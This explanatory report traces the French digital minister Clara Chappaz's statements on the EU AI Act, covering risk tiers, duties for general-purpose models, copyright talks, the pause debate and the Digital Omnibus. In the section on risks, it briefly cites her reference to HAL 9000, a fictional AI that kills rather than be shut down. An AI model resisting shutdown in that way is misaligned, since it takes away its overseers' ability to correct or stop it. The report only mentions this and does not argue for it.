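The Act sorts AI systems by purpose into four risk levels, according to the consultancy Capgemini (2025). It bans a few uses, such as scoring people by their social behaviour. High-risk systems, such as hiring software, must meet requirements on testing, documentation and human oversight. For limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, the main requirement is to tell people that they are dealing with AI. Minimal-risk tools, such as spam filters, face no particular requirements.

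Clusif (2026), a French association of security professionals, explains that the Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their own products. Developers must document how they built and trained these models and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Stricter duties apply to models that pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the European Commission can also designate models itself. Developers of these models must continuously assess risks, have testers attack the model to find its weaknesses, protect it from theft and tampering, and report serious incidents.

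The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties start in stages. The original dates below come from CDBF's 2024 timeline, *Règlement européen sur l'Intelligence artificielle*. The last column shows the effect of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since July 2026.

| Duties | Original start | After the Digital Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged, with new bans added |
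| New general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk systems that stand alone | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

### Uses or technology?

Chappaz gave her fullest account of the EU AI Act to the foreign affairs committee on 18 March 2025. According to the Assemblée nationale record, she called it "a tool of competitiveness" that ensured fair competition and governed the uses of AI, not the technology. She warned that it must not slow innovation in practice and promised to ensure that France applied it in a balanced way that favoured innovation. She also said that Europe had to design AI, not just consume or regulate it. Her position was close to that of President Macron, who had told the Paris summit a month earlier that Europe needed to cut red tape, according to Silicon UK's *France,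 EU Promise Simplified Regulation For AI Growth*.

Eight days later, before the defence committee, she emphasised the prohibitions more. She told deputies that Europeans had decided together that they did not want certain practices and could be proud of it, even if some people said that Europe regulates while others innovate. She went further in an essay for a special issue on AI from Horizons (2025), the party of the former prime minister Édouard Philippe, where she called the Act "a civilisational choice". She wrote that a system must not only work but also be just.

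These statements are compatible, but the emphasis changed with the audience. She said little about how the Act would make firms more competitive, except that classifying by risk helps them find their way through the rules. It is reasonable to argue that a single EU-wide law is easier to follow than 27 national ones and that it binds foreign competitors too. But many of the companies it was supposed to help were not convinced. Euronews (2025) reported that in July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral AI, asked for a two-year pause.

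Her claim that the Act regulates uses fits its four risk levels but not its rules on general-purpose models, which apply to the developer whether customers use the model to write poems or to screen job applicants. The stricter duties apply above a set amount of computation, regardless of use. ActuIA named GPT-4, Gemini Ultra, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B as models covered when the duties began in August 2025.

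Chappaz could have answered that some of the model rules support the rules on uses. A company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model can't meet its own duties without knowing how the developer trained that model, and the law firm DDG considers the documentation crucial for that reason. That answer would not cover the duties to test a model by attacking it or to report serious incidents, because those duties deal with dangers that come from the model itself.

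She was more exact in her opening statement, saying that regulating uses was the Act's "initial philosophy" and matched the French position in the negotiations. This is correct, since the Commission's first draft, from 2021, had no separate duties for general-purpose models. Later in the hearing she dropped the word "initial" and said that the text provided for regulation by use.

### Did France help to weaken the rules?

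She was answering Arnaud Le Gall, the deputy who had asked who would control the new data centres. He told her that the EU had lowered its requirements in 2023 and 2024, partly under pressure from Google, Apple, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft and partly to satisfy Mistral AI, using innovation as a pretext. He asked why France had pushed for weaker rules, particularly on false news, while Russia, China and people in the United States were attacking European democracies.

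Chappaz replied that France had always argued for regulating AI through its uses. She did not say whether any company had lobbied for that position.

Her reply supports part of his charge. Late in the negotiations, "regulate uses" was the main argument for sparing developers of large models from binding rules. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper that opposed such rules for foundation models, roughly what the Act calls general-purpose models, and proposed codes of conduct instead. Mistral AI, founded that spring to build such models, stood to benefit. The final Act still imposed binding duties, though lighter ones than the European Parliament had first wanted.

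France sought weaker rules for model developers. It is harder to establish whether it did so because companies asked, because a government that wanted a national AI industry had its own reasons to agree with Mistral AI.

On false news, Chappaz noted that the EU had adopted the Digital Services Act, which makes online platforms answer for illegal content and disinformation, during the French presidency in the first half of 2022. This is a fair reply to the idea that France opposes such rules in general, but it does not show what France did after the turning point Le Gall described, which came later. Le Gall gave no example of a rule on false news that France had tried to weaken, and Chappaz did not ask for one.

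### Copyright and training data

On copyright, Chappaz had to satisfy both AI developers and rights holders, whose interests conflicted. Developers train language models on huge amounts of text, images and music, often without paying the authors. A 2019 EU directive allows automated copying for data analysis unless the rights holder opts out.

At the March hearing, Céline Calvez, a deputy from Macron's party, asked how to improve relations between the two sides. Chappaz said the underlying question was how to pay authors, "who create works and not data". The AI Act obliges developers to publish summaries of their training data, and she hoped a Commission template for these summaries would help authors exercise their rights. She cited a deal between Mistral AI and the news agency Agence France-Presse as evidence that the two sides could agree.

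On 2 June 2025 she and the culture minister, Rachida Dati, opened talks between developers and rights holders. Two independent experts led the discussions and could hear other witnesses, according to the Ministère de la Culture's *Lancement de la concertation*. The agenda covered access to cultural data, business models and licences, how opt-outs work, and fair payment. In her speech (Chappaz, 2025, *Lancement concertation IA et culture*), she told creators that she was AI's minister, not its ambassador, and did not play down their fears. She cited an €80 million call for cultural projects involving AI. She promised developers full support and said that they must be able to obtain reliable, varied and legal data, including cultural works.

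Chappaz wanted transparency and traceability for creators, and protection of trade secrets for companies. These aims conflict over how detailed a summary of training data should be. An author needs to know whether a particular book is in the data, but a developer may regard the list of works it used as a trade secret. Chappaz did not say which aim should take priority and left the question to the talks, whose conclusions were due in November, after she had left the government.

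Dati took a harder line. In a statement that summer, the Ministère de la Culture said she believed that every use of a protected work, including in AI, required permission and payment. That goes beyond the directive's opt-out system, which Chappaz had kept on the agenda. The ministry also said France had obtained two points in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models: following the code does not replace compliance with copyright law, and developers may not train on pirate sites. The statement mentions Chappaz only as a partner in the talks, so it is not enough evidence to credit her with those gains.

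### American companies and European rules

After JD Vance's speech, Chappaz said that France would hold foreign companies to European rules. The defence committee pressed her on what that meant at a hearing on 26 March about updating France's national security strategy (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu Commission de la défense nationale et des forces armées*, 2025). Aurélien Saintoul of La France insoumise asked whether France could confront Elon Musk, the owner of the social network X, without waiting for Brussels.

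Chappaz said the Commission must complete its investigations of the platforms and take the time needed to make them solid, because the companies would probably contest the results. She said Elon Musk's X would face sanctions if it had broken the rules. X had withdrawn in 2023 from the EU's voluntary code against disinformation, which 33 parties had joined.

This answer was cautious and probably legally right, because the Commission, not France, supervises the largest platforms under the Digital Services Act, and a hurried fine could fail in court. It also left her firm stance dependent on the Commission's decisions.

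She was more flexible about France's own purchases. The education ministry had just renewed a four-year framework agreement with Microsoft, and Saintoul took it as proof that the government did not follow its own principles. Chappaz said that the contract mainly covered software licences and that sensitive data stayed on the ministry's servers in France. She admitted that the state depended on Microsoft's software and would need secure alternatives before it could stop using it. She said that European providers had only 13% of the cloud market and that Nvidia had a near-monopoly on AI chips, which left France exposed to a change of attitude in Washington.

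Her remedy was the SecNumCloud certificate and public money to develop French and European suppliers. She wanted the highest level of protection only for data in fields such as defence. When Le Gall asked on 18 March why the government did not warn companies that American law could reach data stored with American providers, she accepted that it had communicated too little and promised to do more.

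### The argument over a pause

In the summer of 2025, the EU began debating whether to postpone parts of the Act. The technical standards for high-risk systems were late, and so was the code of practice, a voluntary guide to the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

Poland, which then chaired the Council of the EU, promoted a "stop-the-clock" mechanism at a ministers' meeting in Luxembourg in early June, according to Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen does not rule out delay in implementation of certain parts*. Andrews's *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear* reports that the Czech deputy minister proposed a two-year delay and Spain's minister opposed stopping the clock. Germany was open to later deadlines. The German minister met his French and Polish colleagues in Luxembourg, according to heise's *AI Regulation*, which does not give France's view. Most governments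 said nothing because they had not had time to agree a position at home, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries asked for their wish-list for 'simplification' of digital rules* (2025).

No public statement by Chappaz from June to September 2025 on a pause or on the code of practice has come to light. The closest is a remark in her 2 June speech, before the Luxembourg meeting, that contact with the people affected should enrich the Act so that it could work fully, but she did not mention dates there. She may well have spoken about a pause in a hearing or an interview that has attracted no attention.

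Her own side was divided over a pause. Mistral AI, the company she most often held up as a French success, signed the call for one, but Rachida Dati rejected any delay on 16 June, saying "I'm telling you, no!" (Szczepanski, 2025, *Rachida Dati on the possible report of the IA Act*). Dati had reason to insist, because the copyright duties on model developers were due to start in August.

The Commission refused a pause on 4 July, according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. The Commission published the final code on 10 July, and the duties on general-purpose models took effect on schedule on 2 August. On 22 September, two weeks before Chappaz left office, a Commission official again ruled out a general moratorium, according to Euronews' *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (2025).

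France's public call to delay the AI Act's high-risk duties came from Chappaz's successor, Anne Le Hénanff, who backed a 12-month postponement at a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin on 18 November 2025. *12-month delay for EU AI Act's high-risk regime* (Brandstätter, 2025) reported this as a joint position with Germany. According to CADE's *France joins Germany in calling for a one-year pause*, her reason was that companies needed legal certainty and time to adapt. *France seeks to split AI Act delay from changes* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by January 2026 France wanted to separate the urgent delay from the other amendments so that it could seek deeper changes to the Act.

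The Digital Omnibus went further than the 12 months Le Hénanff had requested, at least for stand-alone high-risk systems, which gained 16 months. The European Parliament approved it in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The European Parliament's *Simplification de la mise en œuvre de règles harmonisées sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) summarises the other changes:

- An AI function in a product no longer counts as a safety component if it only assists the user or improves performance and its failure would not endanger health or safety.
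- Slightly larger companies gain some of the exemptions that small and medium-sized ones already had.
- The Act now bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.
- The Commission's AI Office alone supervises most systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model.

The last change makes the Act differ even more from Chappaz's description, because who supervises a system now depends partly on who built the model inside it.

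The postponement also affects how to judge her promise to apply the Act in a balanced way. During her term, only the bans, a duty to train staff in AI and the rules on AI models took effect. The Commission enforces the rules on models, and its powers to do so began only in August 2026, according to TechRepublic's *EU Will Not Delay AI Act By Two Years*. The high-risk duties, which give national authorities the most discretion over ordinary companies, had not yet taken effect, so she never had to choose between a strict and a lenient reading.

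### Which risks does she talk about?

Chappaz discussed cyberattacks first in both March hearings. She told the foreign affairs committee that they had increased by more than 300% since the start of the war in Ukraine, and that pro-Russian groups were behind most of them. The bill she was defending would extend European cybersecurity duties from 500 French organisations to 15,000.

She next raised disinformation and foreign interference, citing a faked video shown on Ukrainian television in 2022, in which President Zelensky called on Ukrainians to lay down their arms, and recent attempts to interfere in Romania's elections. Before the defence committee she listed weaknesses that AI introduces: algorithms that nobody can inspect, attackers who "poison" training data, dependence on foreign technology, and the manipulation of information. She also worried that AI might leave some people behind,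 noting that 13 million French people already struggled with digital tools.

Asked on 26 March about realistic AI images used for disinformation, she overstated the Act's protection, saying that it prohibits using images to manipulate information. The Act's ban is much narrower, covering manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. For most faked images the Act requires only a label, a duty she mentioned in the same answer.

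No known statement by Chappaz addresses losing control of advanced AI or other extreme risks, such as AI-assisted biological weapons. The closest is a passage about films in her Horizons essay. She recalled that HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would rather kill than be unplugged, and wrote that even *Terminator* had become "nostalgia, not a warning". She saw this change of mood as a reason for vigilance, but she drew a political conclusion, that people must keep responsibility for decisions that machines help to make. She did not discuss whether a real system might resist its operators.

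On 26 March, Frank Giletti, a Rassemblement National deputy, asked Chappaz whether increasingly autonomous weapons might erode human control over nuclear deterrence. She declined to comment because the matter belonged to the armed forces minister, Sébastien Lecornu. Marie Récalde, a Socialist deputy, asked whether France was allowing itself to develop lethal autonomous weapons on the grounds that a human would always be involved. Chappaz described the AI Act's categories of use and said that each state set its own policy within that framework. This did not answer the question. The Act does not cover systems built solely for military purposes, and the law firm Goodwin (2025) describes its national security exemptions as broad.

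Child protection has become more prominent in her work. At the March hearing she gave it one sentence, saying that Europe was the right level for regulating large platforms. Later that spring she campaigned for a European minimum age of 15 on social media and pressed TikTok over "SkinnyTok", a hashtag promoting extreme thinness, which the company blocked in June. Both efforts concerned social media more than AI. Child protection is now part of her remit as Macron's adviser.

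No statement by Chappaz on the AI Act's postponement has surfaced from 2026, either as ambassador or as adviser, so it is unknown whether her views on the Act have changed since she left the ministry. Macron's position on AI and children has hardened. He told Les Echos in November 2026 that if certain uses of AI put children at risk, "then we must ban it" (Loupia, 2026, *Chatbots, jouets connectés*). Chappaz had also argued for regulating AI by use, but nothing public shows what she advised him.
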